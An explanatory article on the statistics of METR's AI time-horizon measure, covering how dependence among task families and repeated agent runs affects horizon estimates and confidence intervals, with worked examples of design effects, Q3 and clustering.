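# Dependence among tasks and repeated runs when estimating AI agents' success rates and time horizons

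## The success regression and the independence it assumes

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in human working time. It is the human completion time at which the agent's fitted probability of success equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, the curve fitted to its test results predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

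*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. It reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart behind that claim is now often cited in arguments about the pace of AI progress, but its points are statistical estimates with wide margins of error.

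The margins of error are hard to get right because the test results are not independent. An agent tries each task several times, and many tasks are variations on one another. Analyzing these results is much like polling eight people in each of twenty households, which gives 160 interviews but far fewer than 160 independent opinions.

### The data

In these tests, an agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop in which it acts. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and METR scores each run as a success or a failure. When a task returns a continuous score, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance and counts any score that reaches it as a success. The data form a table with one row per run, listing the agent, the task, the attempt, the outcome, and the time the task takes a human.

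To fill the last column, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, report in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks in the 2026 suite and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

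The tasks come from three sources. HCAST contains software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. SWAA (software atomic actions) contains single-step questions, such as which file is most likely to contain a password. The first version of the suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53.

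| Source | Human time per task | Tasks, first version | Tasks, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |
| Of which 8 hours or longer | | 14 | 31 |

Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 have measured human times.

METR also labels groups of similar tasks as families. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 crossword are separate tasks in the crossword family. They label families because "performance within families is correlated", and they give each task in a large family less weight so that the suite stays diverse. Version 1.1 has 79 families, which range from 1 to 20 tasks. In the first version, the 66 SWAA tasks fell into only five families, about thirteen tasks each, while the 97 HCAST tasks fell into 46, about two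 each.

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now launches six runs per task, according to its page, so a full evaluation of one agent yields well over a thousand rows.

METR revised the measurements again in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work such as designing AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, from the month before, uses the 228 tasks of version 1.1. Dependence remains a problem in a new suite as long as agents attempt related tasks or attempt the same task more than once.

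### The regression

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the task's human time, and h and β are two numbers estimated for that agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success level p:

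horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For an agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8, the curve predicts a 75% chance of success on a 30-minute task and 25% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 21 minutes. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. The gap at β = 0.8 is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

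To find h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood, which it set out in a note of March 2026 on its modelling choices:

Σ w × [ S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p) ]

The sum is over tasks, S is the fraction of the agent's runs on the task that succeeded, and w is the family weight, which is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family. Each agent's sum doesn't depend on other agents' runs, so METR can fit each agent separately.

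The logarithms make the fit very sensitive to outcomes that the curve gives a low probability. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Occasional failures on trivial tasks therefore make an agent's curve shallower, which tends to move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. METR showed the effect with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Recording every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only add successes.

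Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly included a penalty proportional to β², which pulled all the curves towards shallower slopes. Making the penalty negligible cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's update log up to May 2026 records no other change to the method, and METR describes version 1.1 on the same page as following the original paper with a larger set of tasks.

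### Local independence

The regression is related to item response theory, the branch of test statistics that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. In the standard two-parameter model, the chance of a right answer is σ(β × (ability − difficulty)), with a separate slope β for each question. Kwa and colleagues instead set difficulty to the logarithm of human time, rather than estimating it from the answers, and fitted a slope for each agent rather than each question. This gives a unit that anyone can understand, and an estimate for one agent that doesn't depend on which others took the test.

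Item response theory rests on an assumption called local independence: once ability and difficulty are given, outcomes are independent of one another. Write Y₁ to Yₙ for the outcomes of n attempts, each 1 or 0, and θ for ability, with the difficulties held fixed. Then

Pr(Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₙ = yₙ | θ) = Pr(Y₁ = y₁ | θ) × … × Pr(Yₙ = yₙ | θ)

Under local independence, the joint probability of the outcomes is the product of their separate probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into the sum in METR's log-likelihood. Outcomes can still be correlated under this assumption. Across a class, for example, answers to different questions are correlated because strong students get most questions right and weak students get most wrong. The assumption is only that, among students of equal ability, getting question 4 right is unrelated to getting question 5 right. Local dependence is any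 correlation that remains after accounting for ability.

Nguyen and Fithian write that, without the family weights, METR's fit to the agent data is the maximum-likelihood fit under the assumption that every run is an independent coin toss whose chance of success depends only on the agent and the task's human time. They call this assumption "certainly wrong". The family weights reduce the consequences for the curve, but the model they correct still assumes independence and has no term for what related tasks have in common.

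METR's regression assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its human time. Two tasks that take people two hours therefore have the same difficulty, even if agents nearly always solve one and never solve the other. In a classroom test, by contrast, difficulty is estimated from the answers, so a question that everyone finds oddly hard receives a high difficulty. In METR's regression, any difference between tasks that human time doesn't capture can only appear as correlations among outcomes.

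Tasks that take humans equally long often differ in how hard they are for agents. Kwa and colleagues compared each agent's success rate on each task with the rate predicted by that agent's fitted curve. They expressed each gap as a proportion of the predicted rate, then correlated the gaps across tasks for each pair of agents. The average correlation was 0.38. It would be near zero if human time captured everything that makes a task hard for agents in general.

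### Where the agent data break it

The independence assumption fails most plainly for repeated runs of the same task. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted curve puts its chance of success near one half on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. If runs were independent, six runs of one such task would all succeed or all fail about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)^6). But METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third.

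Across the whole suite, 83% of sets of runs by one agent at one task were unanimous, meaning that the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this share would be about 60% if the fitted curves were right and the runs independent. Even the expected share is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the agent attempting them.

Outcomes of repeated runs on the same task can be correlated even if nothing carries over from one run to the next. One can reasonably treat the runs as independent given that task's own success probability, but the regression assigns the same probability to all tasks of the same length. An analyst who sees GPT-5 fail a two-hour task once should expect it to fail that task again, yet the fitted curve still predicts close to even odds.

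Tasks from the same family break the assumption in a similar way. Suppose the curve gives an agent a 50% chance at each of two crossword tasks. Under local independence, the chance that it solves both is 25%. But if success depends mainly on whether the agent can lay out a grid, it will tend to solve both or neither, and the chance of solving both is closer to 50%.

The shared feature can also be an accident of the setup. In one HCAST task the agent has to search a folder of documents for a fact from what the instructions call "the AR report", but the file is named "ARA report". OpenAI's o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed, and it succeeded in 34% of runs. When Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file names and took the phrase out of the instructions, the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, yet o1's success rate rose to 50%. Any other question about the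 same report, worded the same way, would contain the same mismatch, so the agent's failures on the two would be correlated regardless of how long each takes people. Test theorists call a group of questions that share material a testlet and have models for it.

There is less direct evidence about correlation within families than about correlation among runs. Kwa and colleagues assert that tasks within a family are correlated but give no figure. METR's later practice is consistent with the claim. When it compared rival curves on held-out data, it held out whole families at a time, reasoning that tasks within a family can be similar enough for results on one to help predict results on another.

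### Two kinds of harm

Dependence can shift the horizon estimate, and it can also make the interval around that estimate too narrow. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

A false independence assumption does not by itself distort the success curve. Nguyen and Fithian reject the assumption but note that the success curves may still be sound. The estimate shifts because a family with many tasks is counted many times. Suppose there are ten two-hour tasks, six of which are versions of one data-conversion exercise and four of which are unrelated. An agent that solves all six versions and fails the rest succeeds on 60% of the tasks, and these data alone would put its 50% horizon above two hours. If each kind of task counts once, the agent succeeds on 20%, and the horizon falls below two hours. Both rates are correct. The first is for a task drawn at random from this list and the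 second is for a kind of task drawn at random, and a reader who sees only the horizon can't tell which one it is based on.

A few similar tasks can have a large effect on a horizon estimate. When METR refitted Claude Opus 4.6 without the tasks whose text is public, about 15% of the suite, the model's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR attributes the improvement to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation problems like these.

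Treating repeated runs as independent can make the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks of similar length, eight times each, and succeeds in half of the 160 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 8 percentage points on either side of 50%. If the agent instead always succeeded or always failed on each task, the repeat runs would add no information, the effective sample size would be 20, and the interval would be about 22 points on either side. Real data lie between these two cases, since some tasks give mixed results. The interval would have to be wider again if the 20 tasks came from only a few families.

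METR therefore computes its intervals by resampling families, then tasks, then runs, and refitting the curve each time, rather than from the likelihood. The intervals are wide, but they narrow when tasks are added. On the first suite, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On version 1.1, which has 31 long tasks instead of 14, it was 2.3 times the estimate, an improvement METR attributes to the added tasks. Running the original 14 more often would probably have helped much less, because on most tasks another run gives the same result as the last.

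## Deciding which tasks belong together and measuring how alike they are

METR uses its family labels to weight tasks and to resample them. If the labels don't capture a similarity between tasks, the weights and the confidence interval will be wrong, and readers won't be able to tell from the published horizon. Analysts therefore have to decide what counts as a cluster before fitting a model.

Two tasks belong in the same cluster when something that helps or hurts an agent on one is likely to do the same on the other, beyond what their lengths would predict. Repeated runs of a single task always meet this test, and the next section covers them. Deciding which different tasks meet it takes more judgement.

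### What makes tasks alike

Tasks from the same codebase most clearly belong together. On issues from one of METR's repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. Much of the difficulty was in learning the repository, and that knowledge helps with every issue in it. An agent that was trained on the repository has a similar advantage. Tasks that share starting files are also related, as with the folder in which one misnamed report misled o1.

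Tasks can also share a scoring function. In one of the original RE-Bench tasks, the agent must repair a language model with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside the model). In another, it must build a model from a restricted set of components. Both scores come from the same formula, applied to the model's error on the same collection of web text. An agent that misjudges how this score behaves will score worse on both tasks.

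A trick that several tasks require is harder to spot from their names. Kwa and colleagues list "blackbox" and "symbolic regression" among the hardest tasks for agents relative to their length. Both require the agent to work out a hidden function using few tests. Tasks can also be alike because the same person wrote them. One METR researcher wrote most of the 66 SWAA questions, and that person's habits of phrasing can recur across those questions.

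The human times can also link tasks. When nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, Kwa and colleagues estimated its length partly from how long similar tasks took, so an error in one task's time can affect the estimates for others. METR calculates that only 80% of its estimated lengths fall within a factor of four of the true length.

A fault in the test platform can affect a whole batch of runs, whatever the tasks. When METR moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on both using the first suite (METR, 2026). GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and o3's 50% horizon was 94 minutes there and 78 minutes on Inspect. The gap nearly disappeared on the newer suite, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. Grouping tasks differently can't reveal this kind of dependence, because all of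 an agent's tasks usually run on one platform. An analyst would have to run the agent on more than one platform, as METR did.

### Labels that are too fine or too coarse

Suppose 20 tasks are so alike that an agent always solves all of them or none. If they share one label, METR's weighting gives them a combined weight of about 4.5 (20 × 1/√20). If each has its own label, their combined weight is 20, and resampling treats them as 20 independent tasks. The horizon estimate then depends too heavily on the one skill they test, and its confidence interval is too narrow.

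Labels that are too coarse distort the weights in the other direction. Ten unrelated tasks that share a label have a combined weight of 3.2 when they should have 10. What happens to the interval is less obvious. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the error of an average score when questions come in clusters:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

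N is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j from the same cluster. If the agent tends to get questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products average out to about zero and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. An overly coarse label therefore doesn't widen the interval much on average, but it leaves fewer clusters from which to estimate the standard error.

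With too few clusters, the clustered formula tends to give standard errors that are too small. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the usual econometric guidance of at least about 50 clusters. According to the paper, with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time.

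They also cite Abadie and colleagues, who argue that the choice of cluster depends on how the data were collected, not just on correlation. If a benchmark's builders chose repositories and then took issues from each, a second benchmark built the same way would contain different repositories, so the repository is the natural cluster.

### Repositories as families

Kwa and colleagues treated each repository as a family when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. They applied the same square-root weights as in their main analysis. In each task, the agent receives the project's code and a description of the issue, and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests.

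The families are very uneven in size. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the 500 issues come from twelve repositories and that Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half. The five largest repositories supply over 80% of the issues and the five smallest about 8%, or some 40 issues. *TestGenEval* (2024), a test-writing benchmark that draws on many of the same projects, is similarly uneven. Of its 1,212 problems, 451 come from Django, 239 from the algebra library sympy and 2 from Flask.

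If Django has about 230 issues in SWE-bench Verified, each has a weight of about one fifteenth, while an issue that is alone in its repository has a weight of 1. Django's weights are too low if its issues have little in common. Django includes a database layer, a template language and an administration site, and an agent's result on a bug in one may not help much in predicting its result on a bug in another. But Brand and Denain think that models have probably seen all these repositories in training, including their structure and conventions, and this familiarity could affect every Django issue at once. Clustering by repository is defensible, but twelve clusters, with nearly half the data in one, are a weak basis for an interval. An analyst with access to the code could also group issues by the part of the project they touch and see whether the horizon changes.

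### The RE-Bench tasks and Claude Opus 4.6

RE-Bench may have the opposite problem, with labels that are too fine. Removing the public tasks (28 HCAST tasks, one SWAA task and all five RE-Bench tasks) cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, but moved the horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most other models. To find the cause, METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered.

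| Task | Source | Opus 4.5 success | Opus 4.6 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune GPT-2 as a chatbot | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Build a scaffold for Rust programming problems | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
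| Local research, "which does worse" | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

METR labels each task with its family name followed by its task name, as in "symbolic_regression/level_2". In METR's table, each RE-Bench task has a different family name, followed by "main". METR therefore seems to count each RE-Bench task as a separate family, although they all come from one benchmark and have the same rated length. An analyst can check this in the raw data, which METR links from its page of current figures.

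If the names are a reliable guide, the labels matter a good deal. The RE-Bench tasks have a combined weight of 5 as five families and would have a weight of 2.2 as one. The interval would change even more. When an analyst resamples 79 families with replacement, fewer than 1 resample in 100 leaves out all five single-task families. If the five tasks formed one family, more than a third of resamples would leave it out. Resamples would then routinely give horizons nearer to 7 hours, and the lower end of the interval would probably fall.

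There is some evidence that these four tasks form a cluster, but not much. Results on them improved together from one model to the next, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimisation problems in Anthropic's own tests. The pass marks were also all set the same way, as the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so the marks may all be too high. But Opus 4.5's results on the four tasks differed widely, so the tasks weren't interchangeable for that model. The scores also measure different things, from a chatbot's win rate to the number of programming problems solved.

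The skill that links the RE-Bench tasks may also be needed for other tasks. In one of the eight-hour tasks in the first suite, the agent has to make a trading program run 30 times faster, which is also an optimisation problem. If Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation, the cluster should include that task, but grouping tasks by benchmark would leave it out.

Whether a missed cluster matters depends on the agent. In the original study, every agent but o3 and o4-mini succeeded in 11% or fewer of its RE-Bench runs, about as low a rate as one would expect on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues removed RE-Bench in a robustness check and found their results largely unchanged. The grouping began to matter when an agent did far better on these tasks than on others of the same length.

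The blog post *How to game the METR plot* describes a possible cluster by subject in the first suite. It reports that only six tasks took people between two and four hours, and that most were capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a computer system to find a hidden text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at none of the six, and the author suspects this was because of Anthropic's caution about cybersecurity skills. Even if that guess is wrong, a weakness in one subject could have lowered the curve across that whole range of task lengths, and family labels would not have shown it.

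### Residuals and Yen's Q3

An analyst can test these groupings against the data using residuals. A residual is an agent's success rate on a task minus the rate its fitted curve predicts for a task of that length. If the curve predicts 50% and the agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, the residual is +0.3. Kwa and colleagues divided this difference by the predicted rate, but the plain difference is safer for individual tasks. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs where the curve predicts 2%, dividing gives a value of 9, which can outweigh all the others.

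The standard check for local dependence in test theory is Yen's Q3. For two tasks j and k, it is the correlation, across agents, of their residuals:

Q3 = corr(dⱼ, dₖ), where d = observed success rate − predicted success rate

Suppose four agents have residuals of 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 on a 3×3 crossword and 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 on a 5×5 crossword. The agents that do better than expected on one also do so on the other, and Q3 is 0.93.

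*An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) flagged pairs of classroom test questions with a Q3 above 0.20 or below −0.20. One pair had a Q3 of 0.51 because the later question built on the earlier one, so students who knew the first answer were more likely to get the second. The paper stresses that a high Q3 does not make a question bad. The same is true of agent tasks, where the usual remedy is to group the tasks and keep them.

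Q3 has a slight negative bias. An agent's curve is fitted to its own results, so a better result than expected on one task is roughly offset by worse results than expected on others. With n tasks, the average Q3 under local independence is therefore about −1/(n − 1), a figure from Yen quoted in *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors. That is −0.11 with 10 tasks and only −0.004 with 228. In *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, a study of a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer, the average was −0.016 against an expected −0.019.

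Analysts usually correct for this by subtracting the average. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* cites simulations by Christensen and colleagues that support flagging pairs more than 0.2 above the average, although no single cut-off suits all data. *Development of an exercise programme for balance abilities* reports that other researchers have used cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, and cites advice to have at least 20 items.

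Having too few agents is a more serious problem than having too few tasks. Classroom tests can have hundreds of students, but METR's March 2026 analysis covered 20 models. With 20 models, roughly one in five unrelated pairs of tasks would have a correlation above 0.2 by chance. The 228 tasks of version 1.1 form 25,878 pairs, so more than 5,000 of them would look dependent even if none were. Many of the models are also successive versions from the same company, which makes the effective number of agents even smaller. Tasks that nearly every agent solves, such as most of SWAA, have residuals close to zero and contribute almost no information about dependence.

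The average over many pairs is more reliable than any single value, but averaging over all pairs can hide dependence within small families of tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports an average Q3 close to zero on several language-model benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, about 1% of pairs were more than 0.2 above the average. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well and that shared templates or topics probably explain the exceptions. But in a test with 1,000 questions in 100 families of ten, only 0.9% of pairs come from the same family, so the same 1% could appear even if every question had nine close relatives. It's more informative to compare the average Q3 within families with the average between them, then shuffle the family labels many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. The same comparison, with all five RE-Bench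 tasks under one label, would test whether they belong together.

Q3 also misses a kind of similarity that matters for METR's regression. Because Q3 is a correlation, it ignores any difference that is the same for every agent. If 0.2 is subtracted from all eight crossword residuals, as though every agent found crosswords harder than their length suggests, Q3 is still 0.93. Q3 would also stay near zero for two otherwise unrelated tasks that were both harder than their length suggests by the same amount for every agent. METR sets a task's difficulty by human time, so such an effect remains in the residuals and shifts every agent's horizon.

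### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), picks up both kinds of likeness. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two tasks from the same cluster. An analyst can estimate it for a single agent by multiplying the residuals of each pair of tasks in the same cluster, averaging the products, and dividing by the average squared residual.

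Suppose an agent attempts 20 families of two tasks each, once per task, and the curve predicts a 50% chance of success on every task. Every residual is then +0.5 or −0.5. If the agent gets the same result on both tasks in 13 families and different results in 7, the estimate of ρ is (13 − 7) / 20, or 0.3. Independent tasks would match in 10 families on average, but they would match in 13 or more about 13% of the time, so this estimate is only weak evidence that tasks in the same family are related. With several runs per task, chance variation between runs also weakens the correlation.

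The design effect converts ρ into a loss of information. For clusters of n tasks each, it is

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. The largest family in version 1.1 has 20 tasks. If the correlation ρ between outcomes within that family were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 20 tasks would be equivalent to 20 / 6.7, or about 3, independent tasks. Ignoring the family would then understate the standard error by a factor of 2.6.

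| Tasks in the family | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A family of tasks whose outcomes have correlation ρ provides no more information than 1/ρ independent tasks, however many tasks it contains. At a ρ of 0.3, increasing the number of crosswords from 5 to 20 adds less information than adding one unrelated task.

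Miller's figures for Anthropic models show how much ρ varies in practice. He compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions share a passage of text, and in MGSM each cluster is one maths problem in ten languages. The last two columns of this table are calculated from his ratios, assuming that all clusters in a benchmark are the same size.

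| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error / ordinary error | Implied ρ | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |

How similar tasks look is a poor guide to how strongly their outcomes correlate. RACE-H and DROP both ask several questions about the same passage, but in RACE-H the correlation between those questions is slight. Its effective sample size is nearly three times DROP's, even though it has far fewer questions. Translations of a single maths problem have a ρ of only 0.28.

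When clusters differ in size, using their plain average size understates the design effect. The correct figure is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen task, Σn²/Σn, where n is the size of each cluster. SWE-bench Verified averages 42 issues per repository, but the correct figure is above 100 because 230 of its issues are in Django. At ρ = 0.05, the 500 issues would be equivalent to about 165 independent ones using the plain average, but no more than about 80 using the correct figure.

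The design effect is exact only for a simple average. A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, and it depends most on tasks with lengths near the point where the curve crosses 50%. A family of long tasks can therefore affect a strong agent's horizon a lot and a weak agent's hardly at all. If the five RE-Bench tasks were a single cluster with a ρ of 0.6, they would count as about one and a half independent tasks, in a range of lengths where version 1.1 has only 31 tasks.

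## Using repeated runs of the same task

An agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, because language models generate text partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this chance variation and estimates how likely the agent is to solve that task, but it gives no information about how the agent would do on a different one.

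*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports on six pairings of a coding agent and a model, each run 52 times on a single machine-learning task. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Scores for a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so 52 runs estimate its average on this task to within about 0.0015. But on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code, which another 52 runs on the original flights would not have shown.

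### The variance of an average

Suppose a suite has F families of m tasks, and an agent runs each task K times. Each outcome differs from the agent's overall success rate for three reasons: the family suits the agent better or worse than most, the task is easier or harder than others in its family, and the run was lucky or unlucky. Call the variances of these deviations vF, vT and vR. Averaging over F families divides vF by F. The suite contains F × m tasks and F × m × K runs, so averaging divides vT and vR by those numbers. If the deviations are independent, their variances add:

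variance of the average = vF/F + vT/(F m) + vR/(F m K)

K appears only under vR. Extra runs shrink that term towards zero and leave the other two as they were.

For example, suppose F = 80, m = 3 and K = 8, with vF = 0.06, vT = 0.06 and vR = 0.08. These values are invented, though the layout is close to METR's. The three terms are 0.00075, 0.00025 and 0.00004, which add up to 0.00104 and give a standard error of 0.032.

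Treating all 1,920 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.010, the square root of the total variance of 0.20 divided by 1,920. Averaging the runs of each task and treating the 240 tasks as independent gives 0.023. The design effect, the ratio of the two squared standard errors, is therefore about 5, so the 1,920 runs give about as much precision as 380 independent runs.

The standard error would be 0.037 with one run per task and 0.032 with eight. Unlimited runs would also give 0.032, to three decimal places. Going from one run to eight costs eight times as much and cuts the standard error by 12%.

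These errors also make the horizon estimate uncertain. If all the tasks took people about equally long and the slope β were exactly 0.8, a standard error of 0.032 would give a 95% interval from about two-thirds of the estimated horizon to 1.5 times it. A standard error of 0.010 would give an interval of about 13% either way. METR's intervals are wider than both, often a factor of 2 in each direction, partly because METR also has to estimate the slope and few tasks lie near a strong agent's horizon.

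The analyst can get the correct standard error without estimating the three variances, by averaging each family's results and dividing the standard deviation of the 80 family averages by √80. This gives 0.032. The method works because the family averages already contain all three kinds of variation.

Repeated runs let an analyst estimate the separate variances, which are useful for planning. For a task with observed success rate S, the run variance is S(1 − S) × K/(K − 1), and averaging this over tasks gives vR. Observed success rates within a family differ partly by luck, so vT is their variance within families minus vR/K, which in the example is 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06. By the same reasoning, vF is the variance of the family averages minus vT/m and vR/(mK), or 0.083 − 0.023 = 0.06. For a time horizon, the analyst should make these calculations with residuals, since otherwise differences in task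 length would count as differences between families.

### Why pooling runs is false replication

Miller (2024) recommends asking each question K times, averaging the scores for each question, and computing the standard error from those averages. He splits the variance into a part between questions and a part between answers to the same question. Asking each question more times reduces only the second part. If questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third compared with one answer, four cut it by half, and six by five-ninths. Under the same assumption, more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

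Miller warns against computing a standard error from all the answers pooled, a mistake that experimental scientists call false replication, or pseudoreplication. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a Python library that can prevent this by treating all the answers to one question as a cluster. Chandrahas cites Miller for the claim that accounting for repeated answers can more than triple standard errors, but Miller's factor of three came from DROP, where different questions share a passage. In the 80-family example, accounting for the repeated runs alone increases the standard error by a factor of 2.3 (from 0.010 to 0.023).

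Pooling runs doesn't always change the horizon itself. If an agent succeeds in a fraction S of its K runs at a task, those runs add

K × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

to the ordinary log-likelihood. METR's likelihood contains the same expression without the K. When every task has the same number of runs, K multiplies the whole sum, and the same h and β maximise it. An analyst who enters eight rows per task therefore gets the same horizon as one who enters eight-run averages, but standard regression software will report a standard error 2.8 times smaller (√8). The equivalence breaks down if the fit includes a fixed penalty on the slope, as METR's did until March 2026, because extra rows weaken the penalty relative to the data.

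The number of runs varies across tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe their eight runs per task as approximate, because some runs failed for infrastructure reasons. METR's table for Claude Opus 4.6 includes success rates of 83% and 86%. Eight runs can't produce these rates, but five successes in six runs and six in seven can. METR's likelihood gives each task its family weight regardless of its number of runs. Pooling the runs instead would make a task with twelve runs count more than twice as much as a task with five.

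In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) attempt six tasks from one of METR's own repositories. The model attempted five of the tasks five times each and the sixth eleven times. It scored zero in every run of the sixth. Its average score is 24% if each task counts equally and 20% if each run does.

The effect on a horizon can be larger. Suppose an agent always solves two of four two-hour tasks and never solves the other two, and the evaluator runs each solved task 8 times and each unsolved task 16 times to confirm the failures. Averaging the tasks' success rates gives 50%, so the estimated horizon is two hours. Pooling the runs gives 16 successes out of 48, or 33%, and with a slope of 0.8 the estimated horizon falls to about 50 minutes.

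The evaluator also has to choose the number of runs before seeing the results. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task and the evaluator repeats it until the first success, the recorded success rate will average 69%. Using task averages doesn't fix this, because the averages are biased.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It first draws a success probability q for each task from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1, centred on the curve's prediction p. It then treats the task's runs as coin tosses with probability q. The spread of q depends on a single number φ (phi):

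variance of q = φ × p(1 − p)

φ is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. At φ = 0 all tasks of one length are equally hard for the agent, and at φ = 1 the agent always solves a task or never does. The variance of the success rate over K runs is

p(1 − p)/K × [1 + (K − 1) × φ]

The bracket is the design effect with the runs of one task as the cluster.

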